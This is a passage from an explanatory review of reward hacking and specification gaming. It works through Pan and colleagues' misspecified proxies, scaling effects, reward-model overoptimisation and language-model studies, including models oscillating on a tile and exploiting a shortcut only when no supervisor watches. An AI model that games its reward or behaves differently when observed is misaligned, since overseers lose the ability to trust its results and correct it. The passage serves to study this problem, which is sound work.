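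Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect, named after a perhaps apocryphal story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their model, an incentive is added to whatever the other party already wanted:

new goal = old goal + M.

A reinforcement-learning agent that starts with random behaviour has no obvious earlier goal, so only the measure shapes it. This makes it an extreme case of the cobra effect, though without the hostility that "adversarial" suggests. Like the cobra breeders, the agent still has to raise the measure by one of the other routes.

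Gaming a design generally corresponds to extremal Goodhart, and tampering to causal Goodhart. The catalogues contain hardly any clear examples of regressional Goodhart, perhaps because people would not report a policy as a hack when it is only slightly worse than expected from its score.

### An argument that fits most of the cases

Most of the cases, wherever the fault lies, fit the following argument:

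1. The score records less than the designer cares about.
2. In the situations the designer imagined, a high score and the intended outcome go together.
3. The agent can reach situations in which they come apart.
4. Training favours whatever scores higher there.

If all four premises hold, training will tend to produce behaviour that scores well but fails at the task, though each premise has exceptions.

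**The score records less than the designer cares about.** The Lego reward measured a height but not how the brick reached it. Tests for a coding agent check some of a program's outputs and nothing else about it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on this premise, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Human aims have many dimensions, and an evaluator compresses them into a single score, so very different behaviours can receive the same one. For example, a valid proof and an invented argument may both earn full marks, and strong optimisation then finds whichever is easier to produce.

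But a proxy can fail even when it leaves nothing out. In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, the proxy included every consideration in the true reward but gave too little weight to lane changes, and the true reward still fell. Compression does not explain this case well, because the true reward was also a single number. The argument requires only the weaker premise that the score sometimes ranks a worse outcome as high as a better one, or higher.

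**Score and aim are correlated in familiar situations.** Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were strongly correlated in most of their experiments, including some in which optimising the proxy eventually did harm. The Pong labellers are a counterexample, since their preference for hits differed from the game score even in ordinary play. But the conclusion does not depend on this premise, because an agent would also exploit an obviously bad reward. Designers would replace such a reward sooner, so the premise explains how a faulty reward stays in use long enough to cause trouble.

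**The agent can reach the situations where the reward and the designer's intent differ.** Whether it does depends on the environment, the algorithm and luck. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared six Qbert policies after their longest training runs, three from each of two evolution strategies. One averaged about 263,000 points and the other five averaged less than 17,000, which suggests that only one had found the bug. That policy, with its weights fixed, still missed the bug in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions. A designer who tested it a few times could easily have seen nothing unusual. Krakovna and colleagues expect better algorithms to find intricate solutions that weaker ones miss, which would make this premise true more often.

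**Training favours whatever scores higher.** This is nearly the definition of reinforcement learning, but training can favour only behaviour that the agent has tried. It may also settle on an exploit that scores no higher than the intended behaviour. In the gridworld boat race, moving back and forth earns the same reward as completing a lap, yet both algorithms learned to move back and forth, perhaps because it takes fewer correct moves in a row.

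Language models can show similar behaviour without any training on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted Leike and colleagues' gridworlds to text and showed several models the grid and the available actions without explaining the aim. In one boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off the same arrow tile, and continued even after its reasoning mentioned that it had been going back and forth. In the tomato garden, its average reward was 13.26, but its score on the hidden performance function was only 3.41. That gap is consistent with use of the bucket, although the model did not exploit it fully, since the reward was far below the maximum of about 55. Earlier training on other tasks presumably shaped how these models respond to reward.

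Wang and colleagues think that models and evaluators adapt to each other during training, and that this often stabilises the evaluator's blind spots. But in their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found that updating the reward model prevented lasting exploitation. The difference may arise because the new labels in most of those experiments came from the true game score, whereas a language model's evaluator may be another model with blind spots of its own.

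### The objection that these are only engineering mistakes

In nearly every case somebody made a mistake, and often they could correct it. The gridworld boat race supports this objection well, because its performance function is a short formula that the designers could use as the reward. A programmer could presumably fix the Riverraid bug too.

The objection is weaker when nobody can compute the correct reward. In Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment, every label was right and the program worked as intended. The fault was that the labels did not cover situations the agent would reach later, and the researchers could not have listed those situations in advance. Collecting labels for as long as the agent kept changing worked in Atari, but it took continuing effort that a single correction would not have replaced.

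Mistakes in a reward can also raise the score, whereas an ordinary programming error usually lowers it and prompts somebody to investigate. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent has reason to overcome anything that lowers its reward, but no reason to correct a reward that is too high. The Qbert bug, for example, appeared as an exceptionally high score. It is fair to call these failures engineering mistakes, but ordinary debugging may not catch them because it usually starts with a disappointing result.

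Krakovna and colleagues also expect designers to make more unnoticed assumptions as tasks become too complex to consider in detail. That seems plausible, but the catalogued cases come mostly from simple tasks, so they can't confirm it.

### The objection that intent is too vague

Whether a behaviour counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer intended, and intentions are often unclear. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, for instance, present finding the Qbert bug as an achievement of their algorithm, whereas someone who wanted a program that plays Qbert properly would call the same behaviour gaming. Once somebody states the purpose, however, the question has a definite answer.

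In an experiment, researchers can state exactly what they want. Leike and colleagues wrote a performance function for each gridworld, so anyone can calculate how far an agent fell short. Pan and colleagues did the same with their true rewards.

Leike and colleagues raise a harder version of the objection themselves. They ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket is a cheat and not an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. The agent can't know this from the reward alone, but that is a limit on the agent's information. The designers could easily tell the two apart, because a sprinkler leaves the tomatoes wet.

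To test whether better information solves the problem, Çağatan and Zhao told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its goal in the boat race was to complete laps. Its average performance rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so the unstated goal caused part of the original failure. A related model that reasons at length before acting, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 48.42 without being told the goal. The unstated goal therefore does not fully explain the first model's poor result, though its remaining shortfall could reflect weak planning as much as gaming.

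The objection is strongest when the people involved want different things. Ibarz and colleagues treat the Atari score as the true reward and the labellers' fondness for hitting the ball as an error. A labeller might reply that long rallies are good Pong. The second strategy that Chrabaszcz and colleagues found in Qbert is a similar case. The agent lures an enemy into following it off the edge of the platforms. It loses a life but earns enough points to gain a new one, and it repeats this indefinitely instead of finishing the level. The strategy uses the rules of the game rather than a bug, and a player who cared only about the score might well do the same.

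## Nine misspecified rewards in four simulated environments

Pan and colleagues (2022) wrote two reward functions for each task, a proxy and a true reward. They trained agents on the proxy and used the true reward only to score the resulting policies. Unlike the catalogues, their results include proxies that did no harm.

The study covers nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments. For each proxy, the researchers trained agents of differing capability, for example with smaller and larger neural networks, and checked whether the more capable agents earned less of the true reward.

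### What the agents see and do

The traffic environment simulates cars on a highway. Most follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The policy controls the remaining cars, which are self-driving. For each one, it observes the position and speed of that car and the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets the car's acceleration. On one road layout, cars from an on-ramp have to merge onto the highway. On the other, the highway narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) later reused the merging task in a version where the policy receives 50 numbers and returns ten at each step, and a run lasts 300 steps.

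The COVID environment uses a simulator from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020). It models people who catch the virus, pass it on and recover or die. By default, the simulated community has 1,000 people and room for ten in hospital. Government restrictions have five stages, from stage 0, with none, to stage 4, the strictest. Each day the agent receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the stage. Stricter stages reduce critical cases and deaths but do more economic damage.

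In the glucose environment, the agent treats a simulated patient with Type 1 diabetes, who eats meals and wears a blood-sugar monitor. The environment extends a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Every five minutes, the agent sees the past four hours of insulin doses and slightly inaccurate monitor readings, and chooses the next dose. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill's runs last 5,760 steps, or 20 days.

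The last environment is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies. The agent receives the screen pixels as input and chooses among 18 actions, which combine movement and shooting.

Pan and colleagues trained the traffic and COVID agents with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update. For the glucose agent they used soft actor-critic, which also rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. For the Riverraid agent they used IMPALA, in which many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a single learner. All three algorithms are standard, so an unusual training method is unlikely to explain the results.

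### The nine proxies

Pan and colleagues divide their proxies into three kinds. In misweighting, the proxy contains the right considerations with the wrong relative weights. For example, city planners may want short journeys and little hard acceleration, which burns fuel, but use a reward that barely penalises acceleration.

In ontological misspecification, the proxy and the true reward use different quantities to measure the same concept. Congestion could mean long journeys or low speeds, so a designer who wants short journeys might reward a high average speed.

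Scope misspecification means the proxy measures the right quantity over too small a region or period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

The table lists all nine proxies. A phase transition is a capability threshold at which behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply.

| Environment | What the true reward measures | What the proxy does differently | Kind | True reward falls? | Phase transition? |
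|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
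| COVID | Health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Health, economic and political costs | Ignores political costs | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Gives movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
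| Glucose | Cost of treatment | Rewards low health risk instead of low cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them with a phase transition. Only one of the four misweightings lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four ontological misspecifications and the single scope misspecification. This is some reason to worry more about measuring the wrong thing than about getting the weights slightly wrong. But the researchers chose the proxies and the sample is small, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice.

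The categories also overlap. Ignoring political costs is the same as giving them a weight of zero, so the proxy that ignores them could equally be classed as an extreme misweighting. Two of five misweightings and two of three ontological misspecifications would then have done harm, and the contrast between the two kinds would be considerably smaller.

### The car that stops merging

The clearest failure occurs on the on-ramp, where the proxy rewards the average speed of all cars instead of short travel times. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Highway cars greatly outnumber the stopped ones and no longer had to slow down for merging traffic, so the average speed rose even though the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

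An invented example shows why this pays. Suppose that 20 cars are on the highway and one self-driving car is on the ramp. If it merges, the 20 cars drive at 18 metres per second and the merging car at 15. The average speed is

(20 × 18 + 15) / 21 = 17.9 metres per second.

If the car stops on the ramp instead, the others can drive at 20 metres per second, and the average is

(20 × 20 + 0) / 21 = 19.0 metres per second.

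The stopped car loses 15 metres per second, while each of the 20 others gains 2. Stopping raises the average speed whenever the others gain more than 0.75 metres per second each.

Now suppose each car has to travel 1,000 metres. If the self-driving car merges, it takes 67 seconds and the other 20 cars take 56 seconds each, so the mean journey takes 56 seconds. If it instead stops for so long that its own journey takes 270 seconds, the others finish in 50 seconds, but the mean rises to 60, so the true reward falls even though the proxy rises.

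Average speed and mean journey time diverge because a stopped car's journey keeps getting longer as it waits, but its speed is already zero and can't lower the average any further. In this example, the mean journey time falls as long as the stopped car's whole journey takes less than about 178 seconds, so a brief pause on the ramp would be a sensible way to manage traffic. The harm comes from waiting indefinitely, which the proxy does not discourage.

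A different formula could use the same speeds and avoid this particular failure. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, print two traffic rewards that they credit to Pan and colleagues. One is the plain average speed. The other includes a term that depends on how far each car is from a target speed:

1 − √(sum of squared shortfalls) / (target speed × √number of cars).

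With a target of 20 metres per second, merging in the example gives shortfalls of 2 for each of the 20 highway cars and 5 for the merging car, so the term is 0.89. Stopping gives a single shortfall of 20, so the term is 0.78. Merging scores higher because squaring the shortfalls makes one very slow car count for more than many slightly slow ones. The fault in the original proxy was therefore in how it combined the speeds, and correcting it would not have required better sensors.

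Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained agents on average speed in the merging task and again got a car that stopped on the ramp and blocked everyone behind it. Their true reward is based on commute times and is negative, so scores closer to zero are better. The agents trained on average speed had a median score of −57,380 over five training runs, while a policy trained to imitate the standard model of human driving scored −2,280. Agents trained on the true reward scored −930, so the failure was due to the misspecified reward and not to the task being too hard for the training algorithm.

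### Restrictions before the outbreak

One COVID proxy accounts for health and economic harm but leaves out political harm. When Pan and colleagues trained agents on it, those with larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones. By acting before infections took off, they kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the true reward fell, because it penalises a government for imposing restrictions when there is little sign of infection. Pan and colleagues justify this penalty by citing the risk of public unrest.

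Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill print the formula. The true reward for each day is

−10C − 10P − 0.1(s/4)^1.5 − 0.02|Δs|.

Here C is the fraction of the population that is critically ill, s is the current stage of restrictions, and Δs is the change in stage since the day before. P is the political cost. It is zero unless the stage has just gone up by one and, on the previous day, fewer than 0.5 percent of the population were infected, critically ill or dead. In that case

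P = ((0.005 − ρ) / 0.005)²,

where ρ is the fraction that were infected, critically ill or dead. The proxy is the same formula without the term 10P.

When nobody is infected, the political term imposes a penalty of 10 for raising restrictions by one stage, as much as the penalty for 100 days at the strictest stage. In a community of 1,000, the political penalty disappears once five people are infected. This threshold does match the default assumption of Kompella and colleagues that a government does nothing until at least five people are infected.

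Consider two invented plans for a community of 1,000. The early plan goes up to stage 2 when one person is infected, stays there for 60 days and prevents all critical cases. The late plan waits for five infections and then goes up to stage 4 for 60 days, with an average of five people critically ill for 30 of them. Ignoring the few days spent moving between stages, the totals are:

| | Early plan | Late plan |
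|---|---|---|
| Critical illness | 0 | −1.5 |
| Restrictions | −2.1 | −6.0 |
| Changes of stage | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| **Proxy reward** | **−2.2** | **−7.7** |
| Political cost | −12.8 | 0 |
| **True reward** | **−15.0** | **−7.7** |

The early plan is better for health and for the economy, so it scores higher on the proxy. It scores much lower on the true reward because of the political penalty for its two increases. If the weight of that penalty were 4 instead of 10, the early plan would also score higher on the true reward, and choosing by the proxy would have given the right plan.

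This proxy seems to lead reliably to a low true reward, but reports differ somewhat on what agents learn from it. In the original study, early action kept the average level of restrictions low, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that keeps restrictions high even when few people are infected. Laidlaw and colleagues don't describe the behaviour in detail, but their agents' median true reward was −29.57, compared with −12.26 for a policy trained to imitate what real governments had done.

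### The costlier insulin regime

The glucose proxy rewards an agent for reducing the patient's health risk, using a risk measure from the medical literature. For a blood-sugar reading b, in milligrams per decilitre, the risk is

10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]².

This risk is zero at a reading of about 139 and rises in both directions. Readings of 70 and 280 both give a risk of 25, and a reading of 50 gives 56. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill print a version of this reward that also penalizes the amount of insulin.

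In the text of their paper, Pan and colleagues define the true reward as the expected cost of treatment. They argue that a patient with little money might choose the cheapest treatment over the one with the lowest risk. They put the price of insulin at $0.32 per unit and the average cost of an emergency visit for dangerously low blood sugar at $1,350, based on published figures. Agents with larger networks reduced the health risk further but gave more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved.

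These prices determine when extra insulin pays for itself. Ten more units cost $3.20, so they save money only if they reduce the expected cost of emergency visits by at least that much:

3.20 / 1,350 = 0.0024.

The extra insulin must therefore cut the chance of a visit by 0.24 percentage points. If the chance was 1 percent without it, the chance would have to fall to 0.76 percent. A smaller reduction might still matter a great deal to the patient, but the treatment would score worse on this measure.

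The formula turns these prices into a reward for every five minutes by spreading the cost of emergency visits over time. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' 2026 paper, it charges $0.32 for each unit of insulin and about $0.13 for each blood sugar reading below 70. At that rate, a full year of readings below 70 would cost $13,500, the price of ten emergency visits. Ten units of insulin cost about as much as two hours of low blood sugar.

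The formula does not penalise high blood sugar unless the patient dies. This is a serious omission because patients need insulin mainly to prevent high blood sugar. Giving less insulin saves money and makes low blood sugar less likely. The reward therefore gives an agent an incentive to undertreat the patient.

Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the two rewards, training agents with cost as the proxy and health as the true reward. The simulated patient's median health score was −599,000, far worse than the −72,600 under a policy that imitated a conventional insulin controller or the −43,400 under agents trained on health directly.

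### Why four proxies did no harm

Pan and colleagues' most surprising harmless proxy is the "pacifist" reward in Riverraid, which rewards survival and penalises shooting. The true reward is the game's score, and shooting enemies is an obvious way to raise it. Agents with larger networks shot less, but they also steered better and survived much longer. They earned points by passing checkpoints along the river, so the true reward rose with the proxy.

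As in the boat race, the effect of the proxy depended on the environment. In Riverraid, flying well raised both the proxy and the true reward, while in the traffic task one on-ramp policy raised only the proxy. A designer comparing the two formulas alone might well have rejected the shooting penalty, which seems to contradict the aim of the game, and approved of average speed.

However, the agents that used a simulator bug to hold the plane still were also trained on this reward, and a plane that never moves passes no checkpoints. The proxy was harmless as a general trend but still led to gaming in individual runs, which would be missed by looking only at the trend.

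The other three harmless proxies were all misweightings. A wrong weight matters only if the agent can make a trade that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Suppose the true reward subtracts 2 for every unit of harsh acceleration and 1 for every minute of travel, while the proxy subtracts only 1 for each. If one more unit of harsh acceleration saves half a minute, both rewards fall. If it saves three minutes, both rise. The proxy rises while the true reward falls only if it saves between one and two minutes. Presumably the agents trained with too low a weight on acceleration found few trades in that range.

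The same reasoning may explain the results for the COVID proxy that underweighted health and the Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement. It would also explain why the proxy that underweighted lane changes did do harm, if changing lanes saved the cars a moderate amount of time. Pan and colleagues did not test this account directly, but their results are consistent with it.

A "no harm" result also applies only to the agents in the study. A more capable agent might find a trade that the others missed, as the larger networks in the traffic environment did when they learned to stop on the ramp. For the pacifist reward, the bug already shows one way this could happen.

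### Who decides what the true reward is?

In all nine cases, the researchers decided which of two rewards to call true. A critic could fairly object that some of the results are disagreements about aims and have little to do with misspecification. For example, an agent that prevents an epidemic by acting early has arguably governed well, and one that keeps a diabetic patient healthier for a few extra dollars has done what most doctors would want.

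The glucose case is the most vulnerable to this objection. Pan and colleagues' summary table gives the objective as minimising health risk, but their text treats cost as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues reverse this, as do Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in their 2025 study, treating health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. In their 2026 paper, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill use each reward in turn as the target. The same two formulas have therefore been used to illustrate both an agent that spends too much on health and one that neglects it.

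The original choice has some support, since a treatment plan that ignores the price of insulin may fail patients who can't afford it. But even a very poor patient would presumably want to balance cost against health. The printed cost formula ignores high blood sugar, so it looks more like another proxy than a true reward.

The COVID case is more balanced. Leaving out public support is a realistic mistake for a designer to make, since governments do have to keep it and restrictions that people refuse to follow may achieve little. But the size of the penalty is a problem, because few people would say that one unnecessary tightening of the rules is as bad as 100 days of the strictest lockdown. A smaller penalty could still justify some caution about early restrictions, but it might also remove much of the fall in the true reward, as the two invented plans suggest.

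Pan and colleagues can reply that their experiment does not depend on the true reward being right. It measures what happens to one objective when an agent optimises another that resembles it, so any two reasonable objectives will do. On this view, the glucose case is informative whichever objective is treated as the true one, because agents that optimised health did worse on cost and agents that optimised cost did far worse on health.

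This is a good reply, but it changes what the results mean. If both objectives are legitimate, the agent has served one set of interests at the expense of another, rather than exploited an error in its reward. The remedy is then for the people affected to settle what they want, perhaps by compromise, which a cleverer formula would not do for them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains agents to do well under the worst of many possible true rewards that all resemble the proxy to a given degree. This helps a designer who is unsure what the true reward is, but it helps less when a patient and a hospital each know what they want and disagree.

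The objection has little force against the traffic cases. A designer who rewarded average speed would see at once that a policy that leaves passengers on an on-ramp indefinitely is a mistake, and hardly anyone would disagree. Three of the five harmful proxies come from the traffic simulator, and they are the study's best evidence that a sensible-looking reward can produce behaviour its designer would reject. But this evidence is narrower than the number of environments suggests, because all three involve the same kind of simulated driving.

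## Whether more capable agents game their rewards more

Pan and colleagues built their nine proxies largely to find out whether agents game their rewards more as they become more capable. If they do, a reward that works well with one agent may fail with its successor. The argument for expecting this is short:

1. A more capable agent can find policies that a weaker agent can't.
2. Some of these policies score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.
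3. Training favours the policies that score highest on the proxy.

If all three premises hold, greater capability makes a bad outcome more likely for as long as the reward stays the same.

The second premise is the doubtful one, because more capable agents can also find better policies that don't game the reward. In Riverraid, for instance, agents with larger networks flew so much better that the true reward rose even though the proxy penalised shooting. Experiments are needed to determine how often agents learn policies that game the reward instead.

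### Four ways to strengthen an agent

Pan and colleagues first varied network size. Most of their agents have one network that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates how much reward will follow. The researchers changed the width and depth of both together, so the largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable weights) as the smallest, depending on the environment. A larger network does not always make an agent more capable, so they also tested three other kinds of capability, each in one environment.

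| What increased | Where | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | All four environments | Generally rose | Fell for five of nine proxies |
| Training steps | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Quality of observations | COVID | No clear change | Fell slightly |

In the test of training length, the Riverraid agent had to stay alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. The proxy and true rewards rose together early on, but with further training the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. This appears to be the same proxy that did no harm when the researchers varied network size. If so, its "no" in the table of nine proxies means only that they saw no harm at the network sizes and training length used in that test.

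The researchers varied precision by rounding each acceleration in the traffic simulator to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. A smaller step gave the agent finer control. They varied the quality of observations by changing how many people the COVID simulator tested at random each day, since more tests gave the agent more information about the spread of infection.

These last two results support the argument's conclusion but not its second premise, because the stronger agents did not find policies with a higher proxy reward. They apparently moved to policies with about the same proxy reward and a lower true reward. That is still a problem caused by the misspecified reward, but it is harder to call gaming, and the argument does not explain why greater capability should lower the true reward in such a case.

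### Sudden drops

In each of the four phase transitions, such as the switch from merging to stopping on the on-ramp, the proxy reward jumped at the same network size where the true reward dropped.

A trend measured below the threshold cannot be used to predict the change in behaviour above it. Suppose, hypothetically, that networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 parameters all merge, with mean journeys of 60, 58 and 56 seconds. Extending the trend would give 54 seconds for a network with 100,000 parameters. But if that network is the first to find that stopping on the ramp raises the average speed, the mean journey could take far longer. The earlier figures measure how well the smaller agents merged, and none of those agents stopped on the ramp. A designer who could see only the proxy would mistake the change for a sudden improvement.

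The evidence for these thresholds is fairly thin. For five tasks, Pan and colleagues assembled sets of 10 to 23 policies from networks of different sizes. The set for average speed on the on-ramp has 23 policies, seven of them problematic, and the COVID set has 13, six of them problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards. The sets leave out every policy that seemed ambiguous, so they can't show how many fell between the two groups.

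The paper also reports no repeat runs with different random seeds. The seed can greatly affect the result, as it did for Irpan's pendulum agents. One unlucky run could shift an apparent threshold, although it could hardly produce a consistent pattern across many network sizes. Laidlaw and colleagues' later experiment confirms that rewarding average speed can lead cars to stop on the ramp. But no one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison across network sizes, so the evidence for where the thresholds lie and how sharp they are comes from one study.

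### Whether the measure creates the jump

Research on language models raises a different doubt. Several groups had reported "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole number right is

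p × p × p × p × p = p⁵.

If the chance of getting each of five digits right, independently of the others, rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of getting all five right goes from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. The average number of correct digits rises evenly, from 2.5 to 3.5 to 4.5.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many corrections each needed, the jumps disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, both all-or-nothing. Small test sets add to the problem, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a hundred questions.

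Some jumps remain under a different measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the right answer. Performance still began to rise sharply once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), notes that the statistic behind part of the BIG-Bench analysis can miss an obvious jump, such as scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent from four models of increasing size. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported jumps are artefacts.

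The simplest form of the objection does not apply to Pan and colleagues' study, because its true rewards are not all-or-nothing. A weaker form does apply, because two of these rewards can fall steeply when behaviour changes gradually. A car takes 50 seconds to cover 1,000 metres at 20 metres per second, 100 seconds at 10, 200 at 5 and 1,000 at 1. In the COVID formula, raising restrictions by one stage in a community of 1,000 lowers the true reward by 0.4 if four people are infected, 3.6 if two are and 10 if nobody is. If each larger network raised restrictions only a little earlier than the last, the true reward would still fall faster and faster.

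The loss would still be real, and a designer who cares about journey times has good reason to worry when they rise suddenly, whatever happened to the underlying speeds. The loss might be easier to foresee, though, because another measure, such as how long cars wait on the ramp, could change gradually before the threshold and serve as a warning. The switch from merging to stopping does look like a real change of policy, but without such a measure nobody can say how abruptly it happened.

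### Optimising a learned reward too far

Developers often train chatbots on a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against this proxy for human judgement. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the scores the gold model gave their answers.

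They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimised policy's answers have moved from those of the original. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely follows

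R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how quickly the score improves at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both can depend on the proxy's size and training data, and larger proxies have a smaller β.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 6 answers gives d ≈ 1 and a gain of 0.75. The best of 148 gives d ≈ 2 and the maximum gain of 1. The best of 22,000 gives d ≈ 3, and the gain falls back to 0.75, although these answers have the highest proxy scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

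The curve resembles those from the longer Riverraid runs, in which the true reward rose and then fell, but the decline here is smooth enough to predict, unlike a phase transition. Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, expecting the larger one to over-optimise sooner. Both reached their best gold score at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. The comparison covered only two sizes, and the researchers warn that the pattern may not hold once models can actively manipulate the proxy.

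*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for the curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, which suggests that less capable models can fail in their own ways. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports worse over-optimisation when the proxy was trained on fewer or noisier comparisons. In some cases, any amount of optimisation lowered the true reward.

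Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

Once K is larger than about log M, further optimisation can't help, and adding data raises the achievable gain only slowly. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion (1,000⁴). The researchers tested how the gain depends on data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the best achievable gains closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

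Three studies from 2026 re-examined the effect of policy size, with mixed results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts, while a weak language model checked their answers against a list of criteria. A separate panel of judges gave the larger models higher scores. But as training went on, the weak model credited more criteria that the panel rejected, at a similar rate for all three sizes.

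Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories that a 4-billion-parameter judge would prefer, and tracked the stories' quality with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. When the smaller judge gave only a verdict, larger models did better. When it reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter model still reached the highest quality, but it peaked around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320, and two smaller models peaked at about step 460, near the end of the recorded run.

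One would expect this if larger models exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but it happened with only one of the two kinds of judge, and the results are not averaged over repeated runs. The gold judge may also have weaknesses. In one setting, when a policy's gold rating was at its highest, 94 percent of its stories began with the same line.

Çağatan and Zhao trained models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters directly on gridworlds. In one gridworld, the agent loses reward for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the shortcut counts as a violation in the hidden score either way. Before training, the models did badly on both measures, without the gap that appeared later. After training, two of three runs at 7 billion parameters earned about 25 points of reward and a hidden score of about 10. At 14 billion, the figures were about 40 and 25, so the larger model did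 better on both measures but the gap remained at about 15 points. In the boat race, models of both sizes learned to step on and off a single arrow tile, and the hidden score ended near zero.

In these studies, a larger language model usually does better by the true measure and games a flawed reward about as much as a smaller one. The results may differ from those of Pan and colleagues because these studies covered a narrower range of sizes. Their largest models were roughly 5 to 13 times the size of the smallest, compared with at least 100 times for Pan and colleagues' networks. Language models also learn a great deal before this training begins, so even the small ones may already be able to find the obvious exploits.

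### Thirteen language models with tools

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares finished models instead of training models of different sizes. Each model gets a set of files, tools for running code and 15 minutes per task. The tasks include cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a damaged dataset. Every task has an honest solution but also allows shortcuts, and software checks the record of each run for signs that the model took one.

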